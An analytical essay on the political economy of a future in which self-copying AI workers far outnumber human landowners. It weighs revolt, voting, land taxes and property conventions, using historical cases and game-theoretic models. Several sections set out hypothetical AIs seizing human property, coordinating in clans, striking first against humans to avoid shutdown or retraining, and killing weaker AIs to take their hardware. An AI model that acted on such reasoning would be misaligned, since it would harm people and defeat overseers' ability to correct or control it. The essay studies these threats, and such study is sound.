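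This predicts that a majority that is always ready to revolt is less likely to get the vote, because the constant threat means it can rely on being paid. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in nineteenth-century Europe, built a welfare state without full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. AI workers who could shut down the power grid on any day might likewise receive regular payments but no votes.

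When AIs can copy themselves, more depends on such a bargain. If humans pay $2 a day to every copy, including new ones, the result is the same as when machines owned half of the island. The AI population nearly doubles, and each copy is again at subsistence, with $8 in wages and $2 from humans. Humans keep about $3,900 a day each. Their share of output is now only a sixth, so a revolt that destroyed a fifth would no longer leave the AIs better off. But if humans stopped paying, $8 would not cover the cost of running a copy, and nearly half of the AIs would have to shut down, so the AIs would probably want a much firmer guarantee than a promise.

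Humans may be unwilling to give AIs the vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich can move their capital into untaxable home production, which limits how much a poor majority can take from them. Landowners cannot shield their land this way, so an AI electorate could take all their rent, leaving them hardly better off than a revolt would. The AIs might promise to leave humans a comfortable income, but after gaining the vote they would have no more reason to keep their promise than the elite had to keep theirs.

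Handing over some of the land would give AIs a more durable claim than yearly payments while leaving humans the rest. South Korea and Taiwan redistributed farmland when they feared communist revolution, and Acemoglu and Robinson think this helped them put off democracy for decades. Elites can also use force instead. Acemoglu and Robinson (2005) argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* that elites give way only when repression costs enough, and obedient AI guards could make it very cheap.

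### Land cannot leave

How much owners have to fear from voters also depends on what they own. The political scientist Carles Boix modeled this in *Democracy and inequality* (2001) and developed the model in his book *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003). In his model, voters settle for a low tax on capital that can easily move abroad, because a high tax would drive it away. A mine or a plantation cannot move, so its owner could face taxes of "quasi-expropriatory proportions".

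Owners in this model compare the tax they expect under democracy with the cost of keeping the majority from voting. Suppose excluding the AIs would cost humans $5 trillion a day. If human wealth were mobile and voters could take only a tenth of the $40 trillion, letting AIs vote would be cheaper. If that wealth were all land and voters could take everything, humans would pay to exclude the AIs.

Boix assumes that voters do not take everything, because heavy taxes discourage production. He adds in a footnote that outright expropriation can happen where income does not respond to taxes, and land rent barely responds to them.

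In the growth models, human investors do best by owning land and other fixed factors, but these are also the easiest assets to tax. Software and shares in companies that can move are safer from voters, though rivals may compete away the profits. A company can escape AI voters by moving its servers to a country where AIs cannot vote, but if AIs are in the majority everywhere, the owners of mobile capital are not much safer than landowners.

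Boix's model also includes a middle class, and the rich may offer it the vote in return for help against the poor. The middle class prefers this to letting everyone vote, because it does not want to share with the poor either. The few AI copies that saved early and bought land could form a similar group. Any copy that already receives more than $5 a day in rent would lose if voters divided all the rent equally. Humans could offer these copies votes and legal protection, and the political divide would then be between those with land and those without, rather than between humans and AIs.

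### Each rebel pays and everyone gains

A group does not always do what would benefit its members. *The paradox of revolution*, by the economist Gordon Tullock (1971), applies this idea to uprisings. Rebels risk their lives, but if they win, people who stayed at home also benefit from the new order. Each person would therefore prefer to let others fight, even if they all want the revolt to succeed.

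A single AI among 8 trillion has only a tiny incentive to join. Suppose success would bring it an extra $5 a day for ten years, or about $18,000. If its help raises the chance of success by one in a billion, joining is worth about two thousandths of a cent, and almost any risk of deletion would outweigh that.

Acemoglu and Robinson avoid the free-rider problem by assuming that the rebels can deny a share of the gains to anyone who did not take part. Apolte objects that this works well only when a small part of the population can win a revolt. If a tenth of the AIs could seize all the land without destroying anything, each rebel could receive $50 a day. If nearly all of them had to take part, each would get about $5, which might not be worth the danger. Revolts therefore pay each rebel the most when they replace one rich minority with another.

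Apolte concludes that inequality is neither necessary nor sufficient for revolution, and notes that leaders such as Lenin and Castro did not come from the poor. *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship* (Apolte, 2016) adds an exception that Tullock missed. When people risk or give up very little by taking part, they can each act for their own reasons and bring about a revolution that none of them intended.

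This objection is much weaker if copies act together. Suppose the 8 trillion AIs belong to a thousand clans, about the number that Hanson expected to do most of the work, and each clan decides as one. Each clan would have 8 billion members and would receive $40 billion a day from a successful revolt. If its help raised the chance of success by one percentage point, joining would be worth $400 million a day to the clan, or five cents a day for each member. That is a small reward for a dangerous fight, but far more than a single copy could expect from acting alone.

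A thousand clans can also negotiate much more easily than 8 trillion individuals can. Olson (1993) argues in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that small groups can keep order by voluntary agreement but large populations cannot. Each clan would still prefer the others to take the losses, as in the earlier example of a clan that led a revolt. Even so, if human owners face a few large and united clans, they can take little comfort from the best reason for thinking that poor human majorities seldom revolt.

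### Owned workers, docile workers and workers who want something else

These predictions assume that the AIs can vote or fight, and that they want what the rich have. AI workers that belong to companies have no votes or income, so any money a government paid them would go to their owners. Redistribution then becomes a dispute among humans. If 1 per cent of humans own all the land, those 80 million people each receive $500,000 a day and everyone else receives nothing. The deciding voter has no income, and Meltzer and Richard's model predicts very heavy taxes on the landowners to benefit other humans.

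That prediction depends on poor humans keeping their votes. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take the vote back after granting it. In the past, poor people could also strike or riot, but a strike is useless if nobody needs their work, and a riot is unlikely to succeed against obedient AI guards. The poor might then have only the law to rely on. A large AI workforce that never rebels could therefore protect rich humans while making poor humans less safe.

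Docile AIs would gain no power of their own from the vote, because they would vote as their owners told them to. Someone could run a billion extra copies on polling day for $10 billion. Whoever could afford the most copies would then be the deciding voter, so humans would have a strong reason to oppose votes for AIs even if no AI wanted their property.

An AI might also be independent but have no interest in a higher income. Meltzer and Richard's voters care about leisure and consumption. An AI that cares only about proving theorems wants neither, but it could use more computing power, which takes land and energy, so it might vote for the transfer as readily as an AI that enjoyed luxury. But an AI that wants its human customers to do well might vote against it.

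Differences in goals could also divide the majority. AIs that want to prove theorems and AIs that want to restore coral reefs could agree to take the rent and then disagree about how to spend it. An equal cash payment avoids this disagreement, so it is easy for a majority with varied goals to support.

### Votes for copies or for clans

Hanson wrote in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need to change substantially once people could copy themselves. He added that a large family of copies would have obvious candidates to represent it in a legislature.

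If every copy had a vote, humans would hold only 0.1 per cent of the votes in the example. A clan could gain power by making more copies, so elections would reward fast copying even when it was a poor investment.

If each clan had one vote and each human kept one, a thousand clans would face 8 billion human voters. The deciding voter would be human, so a proposal to divide the rent among AIs would fail. Clans would try to get around the rule, perhaps by slightly retraining some of their members and registering them as a new clan. The law would therefore need to define how different two minds must be to count separately.

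This rule would also leave nearly all of the AIs with almost no say. They would be back in the position of Acemoglu and Robinson's disenfranchised poor majority, so the safety of human property would depend on whether the AIs could threaten a revolt.

A human electorate might even vote for a tax on copies, which Hanson admitted would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich.

In the fixed-land model, landowners would bear the cost of such a tax in the long run. Suppose the government charges $1 a day for each copy and divides the money among humans. A copy must now earn $11 a day to survive, so the number of copies falls by a quarter, to about 6 trillion. The tax brings in about $750 a day per human, but with fewer workers on the land, rents fall by about $870 a day per human.

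Humans as a group therefore lose slightly, while humans without land gain a good income at the landowners' expense. Meltzer and Richard observed that a pensioner with a lot of property has reason to support taxes on wages and oppose taxes on property. In this economy she should oppose both, because a tax on AI wages also lowers her rent. The AIs still running have $10 a day after tax, as before, but there are 2 trillion fewer of them.

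## What history shows about poor majorities and rich owners

Poor majorities have had the vote in many very unequal countries and have taken fairly little from the rich. Meltzer and Richard's model implies that the spread of democracy should have cost the rich a large part of their income. Wars, revolutions and dictators have usually done far more damage to large fortunes than voters have.

### When poor people got the vote

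Acemoglu and colleagues followed up to 184 countries from 1960 to 2010 and checked whether taxes and inequality changed after a country became democratic. Democracy raised tax revenue as a share of output by about 16 per cent, so a country that had collected 16 per cent of its output in taxes would end up collecting about 18.5 per cent. The full effect took around 15 years to appear. In the simple model, by comparison, voters in the world of 8 trillion AIs would take a third of all output at once.

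The effect on inequality was weaker still. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 100 when one person has all of it. One of the larger estimates is that democracy lowered the coefficient by 2 points within five years, but this is too imprecise to rule out no change. The data on inequality are poor, and other things often change when a country becomes democratic, so Acemoglu and colleagues do not treat their results as proof of cause and effect.

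Several things could explain why voters take so little from the rich. The rich can respond to losing formal power by spending more on lobbying, political parties or control of the local police. Constitutions and courts may also limit what a majority can do. Sometimes the middle class gains the most power and uses it to take money from both the rich and the poor.

Boix's model implies that landowners have the most to fear from voters, because they cannot move their land abroad. But democracy tended to increase inequality in countries where a few families owned most of the land, probably because those families kept control of politics. Human landowners in an AI economy could also try to keep control of politics, but they would need AI lobbyists and police who stayed loyal to them.

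South Africa is one of the closest recent cases to a small, rich group giving the vote to a much larger and poorer one. White minority rule ended in 1994 under a constitution that protected property, and most white owners kept theirs. Inequality rose between 1990 and 2000, partly because some black South Africans could now enter well-paid jobs that the old laws had closed to them.

The evidence on why elites extend the vote fits the theory better. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied Europe from 1820 to 1938 and used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened each government probably felt. Governments were more likely to extend the vote when the threat was greater, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts. So fear of revolution seems to win the poor the vote, even though they then use it to take less from the rich than the rich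 expected.

### War and taxes on the rich

Democracies may collect more tax without taking much more from the rich in particular. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) compared top income tax rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. They found no sign that giving all men the vote raised these rates. High inequality did not lead to higher rates later either.

Mobilising a large part of the population for war raised a country's top tax rate by about 15 to 17 percentage points. Before 1914, no country's top income tax rate had been above 10 per cent, according to Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. The American rate then rose from 7 to 77 per cent during the First World War, and the French rate rose from 2 per cent in 1915 to 50 per cent in 1919, according to Michigan Radio.

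Scheve and Stasavage think the reason was fairness. If the state forces poor men to risk their lives while rich men stay at home and profit, heavy taxes on the rich look like compensation. Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, trade unions demanded the "conscription of wealth", and an income tax bill followed in July. War seems to have had a stronger effect in countries with competitive elections, so votes may matter more once the majority has a convincing grievance.

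Haffert (2019), in *War mobilization or war destruction?*, disputes part of this. Taxes on the rich rose much less in countries where the war had destroyed a lot of capital, and he argues that these countries kept taxes lower because they needed investors to rebuild. That need would do little to protect human landowners in an automated economy, because land exists whether or not its owner is content, and AI workers could build the power stations themselves.

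The argument that worked best for poor humans was that they had earned a share of the nation's wealth by defending the country. Military technology may also remove that argument. Scheve and Stasavage note that precise long-range weapons have already made mass armies less useful. If machines do all the fighting, the poor can no longer make this argument, but self-owning AIs that defended human property might.

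In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that large falls in inequality have nearly always followed mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or plague, and that most peasant revolts failed. Plagues reduce inequality by making labour scarce, as in medieval England. Workers that can be copied could hardly become scarce this way, because factories could replace lost copies within months. Mass warfare, revolution and state collapse could still happen. But Scheidel studies inequality, and a country can become much more equal while its richest families remain very comfortable.

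### Who takes land

Since most human wealth in the example is land, the history of land reform is probably the most relevant evidence. The political scientist Michael Albertus found that Latin American governments expropriated about 140 million hectares of private land between 1951 and 1990, roughly the area of Spain, France and Germany combined.

In *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America*, Albertus reports that dictatorships took an average of 1.9 per cent of farmland a year and democracies 0.9 per cent. The chance that a government would take at least 3 per cent of all farmland in a single year, measured over five years, was about 24 per cent under a dictatorship and 6 per cent under a democracy. Nicaragua's revolutionary government took 63 per cent in 1979. The two largest democratic reforms, in Guatemala and Chile, ended in military coups, and much of the land went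 back to its former owners.

Albertus explains this in his 2015 chapter *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*, arguing that governments redistribute land when the people who run the state are not allied with the landowners and no court or legislature can stop them. A new dictator then has good reason to take the land, because doing so ruins a group that might overthrow him and shows his supporters that he is on their side. It also seems to work. In *Political regimes and redistribution*, Albertus (2011) found that dictators who expropriated the elite tended to stay in office longer.

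Redistribution did not always benefit the poorest people. Peru's military government carried out about 15,000 expropriations between 1968 and 1980. *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* finds that the land went to relatively well-off rural workers, who were best able to organise resistance if the government left them out.

Zimbabwe's history fits this account well. White farmers kept most of their land for twenty years after majority rule began in 1980. The seizures started in 2000, when Robert Mugabe had just lost a referendum and faced a strong new opposition party that many of the farmers supported.

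Other researchers have found a more favourable role for democracy in land reform. Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubaşoğlu (2019), in *The political economy of land reform enactments*, counted 372 major reforms in 165 countries between 1900 and 2010, and found that reforms to help the poor became more likely after a transition to democracy. But their count doesn't measure how much land was redistributed, so a modest law counts as much as Cuba's revolution. Bagnall (2025), in *Land Reform and Political Change in the Postcolonial World*, divided 123 reforms by type. Democracies mostly chose the type that relied on voluntary sales and secure property rights (86 reforms), while the 37 reforms in which the state seized or reallocated land were concentrated in authoritarian countries.

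So both findings could be right. Democracies may carry out land reform often but usually pay owners for the land, while dictatorships are more likely to seize it. Davies, Mehlum and colleagues point out that landowners can lose income under democracy even if they keep their land. A tax on the whole rent would leave a human owner with the land but no income from it to live on.

This evidence suggests that human owners should worry less about the number of poor AIs and more about who controls the state. If humans own the land but AI officials and soldiers run the government, the rulers and the landowners are separate groups, which is the first of Albertus's two conditions. The second is met if courts cannot restrain the rulers. A human dictator with an obedient AI army would meet both conditions, even if no AI wanted anything for itself.

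### What happened to Europe's landed aristocracy

Europe's aristocracy lost its position more slowly, and Millidge expects something similar to happen to human owners. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government. Factories and railways needed enormous investment, so aristocrats should have been in an excellent position. Yet within one or two centuries they went from ruling most of Europe to having little or no influence, even in countries where the change was peaceful.

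The usual reply is that many of their heirs are still rich. Britain is the best place to test this, because its landowners never lost a revolution to their tenants. In the 1870s, about 7,000 people owned four fifths of the country's land. Landowners have since lost nearly all their political power. The House of Lords gave up its veto over most laws in 1911, and most hereditary lords lost their seats in 1999.

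The economic decline was just as steep in relative terms. According to the economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), British farmland was worth about four years of national income in 1700 and made up more than half of the country's wealth. It is now worth less than a tenth of one year's income and makes up under 2 per cent of all wealth. But the British economy has grown more than a hundredfold since 1700, so the farmland is probably worth more than it was then, even after adjusting for inflation. A family that kept all its land would still have been able to live as comfortably as before, despite losing nearly all of its economic importance.

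Taxes reduced that comfort, though not to the level of ordinary people. Scheve and Stasavage reproduce estimates of the share of income that British people at different levels paid in tax:

| Yearly income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| £1,000 | 5% | 17% | 12% | 32% |
| £10,000 | 8% | 43% | 39% | 68% |
| £50,000 | 8% | 51% | 57% | 91% |

In 1913, someone with £50,000 a year had about 480 times as much left after tax as someone with £100. By 1941, they had 57 times as much. That was a huge loss, but what remained still paid for a very pleasant life. Some families did far better, especially those with land where the new economy needed it. The Grosvenors have owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, two of the most expensive parts of London, since 1677, and they are still among the richest families in Britain.

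Britain's great landlords were unusually lucky, however, and judging by the heirs who are still rich today misses most of the families who lost everything. England and Scotland together had only 322 peers in 1707, while Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles later that century, about 2 per cent of its people. Many of them lived in Russia, Poland and Hungary, where revolution or communist-backed land reform eventually took the estates.

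Industrialists and workers could overtake the aristocracy because they earned more than they needed to live on and saved or invested some of it. AI workers at the Malthusian limit would have nothing to save, so they could not overtake human owners this way unless they had started saving while wages were still high.

A less encouraging difference is that aristocrats could join the class that was replacing them. They put money into railways, sent their sons into banking and married the daughters of manufacturers. Human owners won't be able to become AIs unless people learn to upload their minds.

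### Why workers support pensioners

Pensioners are the most hopeful comparison. They do no paid work and live on what younger people produce, and workers in rich democracies could easily outvote them. Yet rich countries spend around 8 per cent of their output on public pensions, and Italy spends about twice that.

The law does not protect these payments. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that paying into Social Security, the national pension system, gives a worker no property right to a pension, so Congress can cut it. Private savings have no special protection either. The German inflation of 1923 wiped out the savings of people who had retired on government bonds, while people who owned land or factories kept them.

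Politics matters much more. Old people vote at high rates. In the 2020 American election, turnout was 76 per cent among citizens aged 65 to 74 and 51 per cent among those under 25. High turnout would help humans in the AI example only if AIs had no vote or each copy clan had just one.

Family ties also give workers a reason to protect state pensions, since many would have to support their parents or grandparents if the state stopped paying. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010, largely because foreign lenders demanded it, and the lenders' own parents did not depend on Greek pensions. An em might remember human parents or children, at least in the first generations. A designed AI has no relatives to support, although its developers may have trained it to care about people.

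Workers also expect to grow old. A woman of 40 who votes to abolish pensions saves on taxes for 25 years but then has no pension herself, so it's a bad bargain even if she cares only about herself. This protection probably transfers least well to AIs, which can become obsolete but don't age, and can be certain that they will never become old humans.

Finally, young people are badly organised and have little in common besides their age, whereas AI copies with the same values could agree on a policy much more easily.

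In the AI example, giving each human $200 a day would take only about 1.3 per cent of output, a sixth of the share that rich countries now spend on pensions. But AIs that felt about humans as workers feel about pensioners might gladly pay that much and still see no reason to let humans keep the rest of their rent.

### Where the comparisons break down

These cases are enough to refute simple claims. South Africa shows that a poor majority that gains the vote does not always take a rich minority's property, and Zimbabwe shows that property can look safe for twenty years and then be lost in two or three. Britain's landowners show that a group can lose its dominance and stay rich.

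These historical cases are much less useful for estimating probabilities. The tax studies depend heavily on the two world wars, which affected many countries at once, and Albertus's land figures come from one region during the Cold War. More importantly, every case involves a single species. Human populations take decades to double, and a rebel who dies cannot be replaced by a copy with the same skills and loyalties. The children of rich and poor can marry each other, and the rich need the poor to grow food, nurse the sick and serve in the army. Nobody knows which of these facts kept property safe, because none of them has ever been absent from a whole society.

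The historical speeds may not apply to AIs either. If democracy takes 15 years to have its full effect on taxes because people are slow to form parties and learn to govern, AIs that think a thousand times as fast might reach that point in about five days. If the delay comes from building tax offices and schools, it would shrink much less.

A few societies did replace their workers or soldiers by buying people instead of relying on births, which is a little closer to copying AIs. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, nearly nine tenths of the people were enslaved in 1789, and most of them had been born in Africa. They had few family ties to the planters, and only a small minority could expect to be legally freed. They rebelled in 1791, while the French Revolution was dividing the colony's free population, and by 1804 the planters had lost all their property there.

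Egypt's rulers bought enslaved boys, mostly from the steppes north of the Black Sea, and trained them as elite soldiers called Mamluks. The boys had no local relatives, so their masters expected them to be loyal. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and took over the country, which they ruled for more than 250 years. They gave the income from the land to their own officers, and the peasants who farmed it stayed poor.

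## Would AI workers have reason to uphold human property?

Unlike the Mamluks, who had no stake in the property system they took over, AI workers might have one if the courts that protect human owners also protect what the AIs earn. An AI that helped to rob humans would then weaken the rules that stop other AIs from robbing it. This argument requires AIs to have something they are afraid of losing, but it doesn't require humans to control AIs or AIs to like humans.

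### Short people, tall people and retirees

Hanson made an early version of the argument in 1994, when he asked what would happen if ems refused to repay their loans and seized other people's capital. He compared this to short people rising up one night and killing all the tall people. The short people might well succeed, but blond people could be the next victims, and nobody knows where the killing would end. Short people also have tall friends. He thought such revolts are rare for these reasons.

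He therefore advised letting ems live and work among humans, and letting both groups lend and sell to each other through the same institutions. He warned against banishing ems to space or the seas, treating them as property, or taxing them especially heavily. The last warning limits his own proposal to tax ems to help humans who lose their wages, and he did not say how heavy a tax would be too heavy.

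In 2009 Hanson compared humans to someone choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she wants low prices and protection from thieves, and cares much less about what the locals believe. Hanson thought humans should judge very capable robots the same way. If robots settled their disputes with humans under the law they used among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their savings in a world they barely understood.

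In *The Age of Em*, Hanson based his hope that ems would uphold human property on shared institutions and on ems keeping many direct social ties to humans. Caplan replied on Econlib that the argument was "much weaker than it looks", because small risks add up over many em generations. At forty generations a year, keeping the yearly risk below 1 per cent would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 4,000 per generation.

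Caplan's calculation treats the risk in each generation as independent. But if property rules have lasted for centuries, each new generation has more reason to expect everyone else to keep following them, so the risk might fall over time. The calculation is still a useful warning, because humans could lose everything in a single generation and would have about nine days to notice.

Hanson later gave a talk to about 70 retired people, which he described in his blog post *Retiring Humans*. Many in the audience thought that only empathy stops younger people from killing pensioners and taking their money. Hanson thought they were overlooking economic reasons for respecting property. A reader objected that robots would have "a pretty clear characteristic to coordinate around" if they wanted to pick out victims.

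### Property as a convention

Guive Assadi gives the most detailed version of the argument in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He describes secure property as a *focal point*, an arrangement that each person follows because they expect others to follow it too.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where everything the federal government doesn't own is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide up the wealth, and Alaska could not stop them by force. He thinks they hold back mostly because everyone else would wonder whether they were next. People who expect to lose what they produce have little reason to work or invest, so there would soon be less to buy as well. Assadi expects AIs to reason the same way about humans, even if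 human labour is worthless by then.

As evidence that expropriation does this much damage, he cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, seized grain from peasants and banned private trade. He said in a February 2026 interview that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg together lost almost 60 per cent of their people.

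A civil war caused some of that collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who farmed the land and ran the factories, whereas human owners in an AI economy might not run anything. South Korea and Taiwan are closer comparisons, and they show that taking land from people who only collect rent does not have to ruin an economy. Around 1950 both governments made landlords give up farmland for less than its market value, and both economies then grew very fast.

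Assadi's own proposal also takes away one kind of property, because companies can no longer own AIs if AIs own themselves. He compares this to the abolition of slavery, after which people kept the other things they owned. The comparison is reasonable, but it shows that a society can abolish one kind of ownership without making other owners fear for their property. AIs might decide that they can do the same with human landlords' ownership of land.

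### Who would be next

Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, pressed Assadi on this point in the episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Filan said that property rights are useful because they get productive people to do useful things, so AIs could remove the humans, who produce nothing, and leave everyone else alone.

Assadi replied that most AIs will eventually become useless too. Suppose there are weak, medium and strong AIs, and the weak ones still have jobs. They know that better models will replace them, and they hope to live on their savings afterwards. If the stronger AIs take everything from humans because humans no longer work, the weak AIs can expect to lose their savings the same way once they are replaced.

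AIs' reasons to uphold human property would depend a great deal on how they described the people being robbed. If they thought of the victims as "humans", no AI would need to worry about being robbed next, because an AI can't turn into a human. But if they thought of the victims as "owners who no longer work", every AI that expected to become obsolete would have a reason to object.

History partly supports both readings. In the 1830s the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and drove them off their land, and Georgia gave much of it to white settlers by lottery. Assadi considers this a damaging mistake, because tribes further west no longer had any reason to trust American promises. But while the precedent frightened people who resembled the victims, it did not make white landowners fear for their own farms.

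*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a case in which the damage from confiscation did spread to other groups. The Portuguese Inquisition went after rich merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated everything they had. Anyone who had lent money to an arrested merchant lost it, so foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. The Inquisition nevertheless lasted until 1821, so harm to bystanders does not guarantee that anyone will stop the confiscations.

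Lending of this kind would protect humans if they owed AIs money, because AIs that robbed humans would lose what they had lent. In the Malthusian scenarios, however, it is mostly AIs that owe humans. Ems owe humans for their hardware and AI workers pay rent to human landowners, and expropriation would cancel those payments.

Filan also asked about a workforce in which 60 per cent are AIs good enough never to become obsolete and 40 per cent are weaker AIs. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might respond to an attack on humans with a general strike, or at least demand higher wages. Filan pointed out that the strong AIs could kill the weak ones and run copies of themselves on the captured hardware, which no human conqueror has been able to do. Assadi thought the weak AIs might destroy their computers first. He added that an economy will probably always need small, cheap models for simple work,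 so the victors would have to replace the ones they killed.

Both men admitted that some of this is quite speculative. They discussed whether AIs might want to retire for its own sake, and whether changing fashions could make even a perfectly engineered AI obsolete. Assadi suggested that if AIs can keep upgrading themselves to stay useful, humans may be able to as well. Filan thought that would be harder, because nobody designed the human brain for easy upgrades, as engineers can with an AI.

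Filan's best counterexample was that most people who expect powerful AI still eat pigs and other animals. If people refrained from harming weaker creatures because they feared stronger ones might copy them, most of these people would have stopped eating meat. Assadi replied that pigs can't understand or return a promise, and that humans have only recently begun to worry about future AIs, whereas AIs will always know that better AIs are coming.

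### AIs that are better at cooperating

AIs would have less use for a convention about property if they could agree among themselves who gets what. Assadi doubts they will ever negotiate that well. Even perfectly rational negotiators can fail to agree when each side hides its strength, or when neither can credibly promise how it will behave later. Two groups of AIs might jointly build another AI to enforce their treaty, but one of them could secretly give it a weakness to exploit.

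He also argues that a large difference in skill doesn't lead to theft when both sides live under the same law. A man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand how Amazon is organised, yet Amazon doesn't take his stall. One weakness in this analogy is that the stall is worth nothing to Amazon, whereas humans might own all the land. Another is that copies of one mind share the same values, so they could trust each other far more than Amazon's managers can.

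AIs might not need to conspire to undermine human property. Filan imagined many AIs, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of stealing something from humans, and worried that one theft would make the next more likely. If those chances are independent, a first theft becomes more likely than not with just 139 AIs. Assadi said this was somewhat concerning, but that AIs might police each other to protect the system. Thefts happen every day in countries where property is very secure, which suggests he could be right, although the police in those countries work for property owners.

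### Workers with nothing to lose

An AI worker at the Malthusian limit has no savings, so it will shut down when it becomes obsolete whether or not human property is safe. Assadi's reply about obsolescence therefore works only for AIs with savings, though he assumes AIs will have accumulated some.

Suppose, as in the world of 8 trillion AIs, that taking all the human land would bring each AI an extra $5 a day. An AI that also has an income from property must ask whether the robbery would put that income at risk. The more it owns, the smaller the risk that would deter it:

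| AI's own income from property | Added risk of losing it that cancels a $5 gain |
|---|---|
| $0 a day | No risk is enough |
| $5 a day | 100% |
| $50 a day | 10% |
| $500 a day | 1% |

Poor AIs would still have a reason to avoid chaos. If output fell as it did in Russia, most of them could not pay for electricity. This risk might stop them from burning down data centres, but it would give them no reason to oppose an orderly transfer of ownership that kept the power on.

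Owning assets may change how people think about conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave Israelis a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares. The participants became more likely to vote for peace. Nobody knows whether owning shares would affect an AI the same way, but an AI with any long-term goal would have a use for the money.

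Low wages do not rule out savings, since a large clan can grow rich on a tiny surplus per copy. Such a clan would have good reason to defend property law. Human owners might then depend on a few rich clans to hold back a very large number of poor workers.

### Taxing humans off their land

AIs could also take human wealth without breaking any law. The American writer Henry George proposed in 1879 that governments tax away the rent of land and abolish other taxes. Critics of the shared-law argument have suggested that AIs might adopt the same policy. A human who owned a flat that could hold several hundred racks of computers would then owe tax as if it did hold them, and would have to sell.

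On the hypothetical island, suppose each of the 1,000 people owns one acre, lives on a tenth of it and lets the rest. An acre rents for $40,000 a day once the AI workforce has grown. Under a 90 per cent tax on the rental value of her land, an islander owes $36,000 a day, exactly what she earns from the nine tenths she lets. Any higher rate would force her to give up some of the land she lives on. An AI with all its wealth in computer chips would pay nothing.

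Such a tax sets a much less alarming precedent than theft. It applies the same rule to everyone, has a respectable history, and doesn't discourage anyone from building anything. Assadi himself observes that property law has varied widely across places and periods, and that property is extremely secure in the Nordic countries, where taxes are high. AIs could therefore keep their own property secure and still tax most humans into poverty.

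Defenders of human property can reply that the next tax might fall on any group of AIs. If nobody knows who will hold power later, everyone has some reason to prefer limits on what a majority can take. AIs that own land would also pay George's land tax, so they would probably vote against it. Human owners are again safer if AIs have savings, in this case particularly if those savings are in land.

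Dwarkesh Patel thinks AIs might support humans for the same reason that workers put up with taxes. He estimates that about a fifth of the income of an American who earns over $100,000 goes to old people, most of whom that person has never met. Workers accept this because paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or moving abroad, though they might leave if the rate were 99 per cent. Similarly, an AI company that set up on its own in the desert would fall behind rivals that leased existing factories and power supplies from humans, as long as human laws were not too burdensome.

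This is a plausible account of the early years, when AIs earn far more than they cost and humans own things that would take a long time to replace. It is less plausible once AI wages fall to subsistence. A copy that needs $10 a day to run and pays a fifth of its income in tax must earn $12.50. In the world of 8 trillion AIs, about half would have to shut down before wages rose to that level. A tax that would only annoy an American professional would therefore threaten trillions of AI workers with deletion. If the tax existed from the start, nobody would create the extra copies, and none would have to shut down.

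### Salib and Goldstein's game

Patel's companies keep the peace because they gain from trade. Salib and Goldstein model that kind of peace as a game between humans and AIs whose goals conflict. At present the law treats AIs as property, so a company may switch off or retrain any AI that pursues aims the company doesn't want. An AI capable of resisting has a reason to strike first. These are the payoffs if each side can either attack or leave the other alone:

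| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by keeping the peace. If humans are peaceful, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for AIs in both cases, and humans face the same payoffs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had kept the peace. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

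Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise not to switch AIs off is fragile, because humans lose exactly as much from it as AIs gain. Suppose humans get a payoff of 5,000 by controlling AIs that don't resist. They could give the AIs 1,500, which is more than the AIs would get by fighting, and keep 3,500. But if control is worth only 3,999, giving the AIs the 1,000 they need would leave humans no better off than under mutual peace. Humans would also be tempted to break the promise later, and AIs would know it.

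Contracts change the incentives because both sides gain from each trade. For instance, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could make either side pay if it broke the agreement. In the model, each honest trade is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it would gain from a successful surprise attack.

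Peace still depends on trust, because an AI that expects humans to attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs legal rights would help by showing them that humans intend to cooperate.

They leave out the chance that trade will end, and say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more trades are necessary. That is true only if the discount is small. If there is more than a 1 in 1,667 chance after each trade that humans will have nothing more to sell, the expected value of all future trades is below 5,000, however long both sides hope to continue. The numbers are illustrative, but the problem applies to any version of the model. If AIs know when human work will become worthless, they benefit from attacking just before that date, and humans who expect that attack benefit from attacking even earlier.

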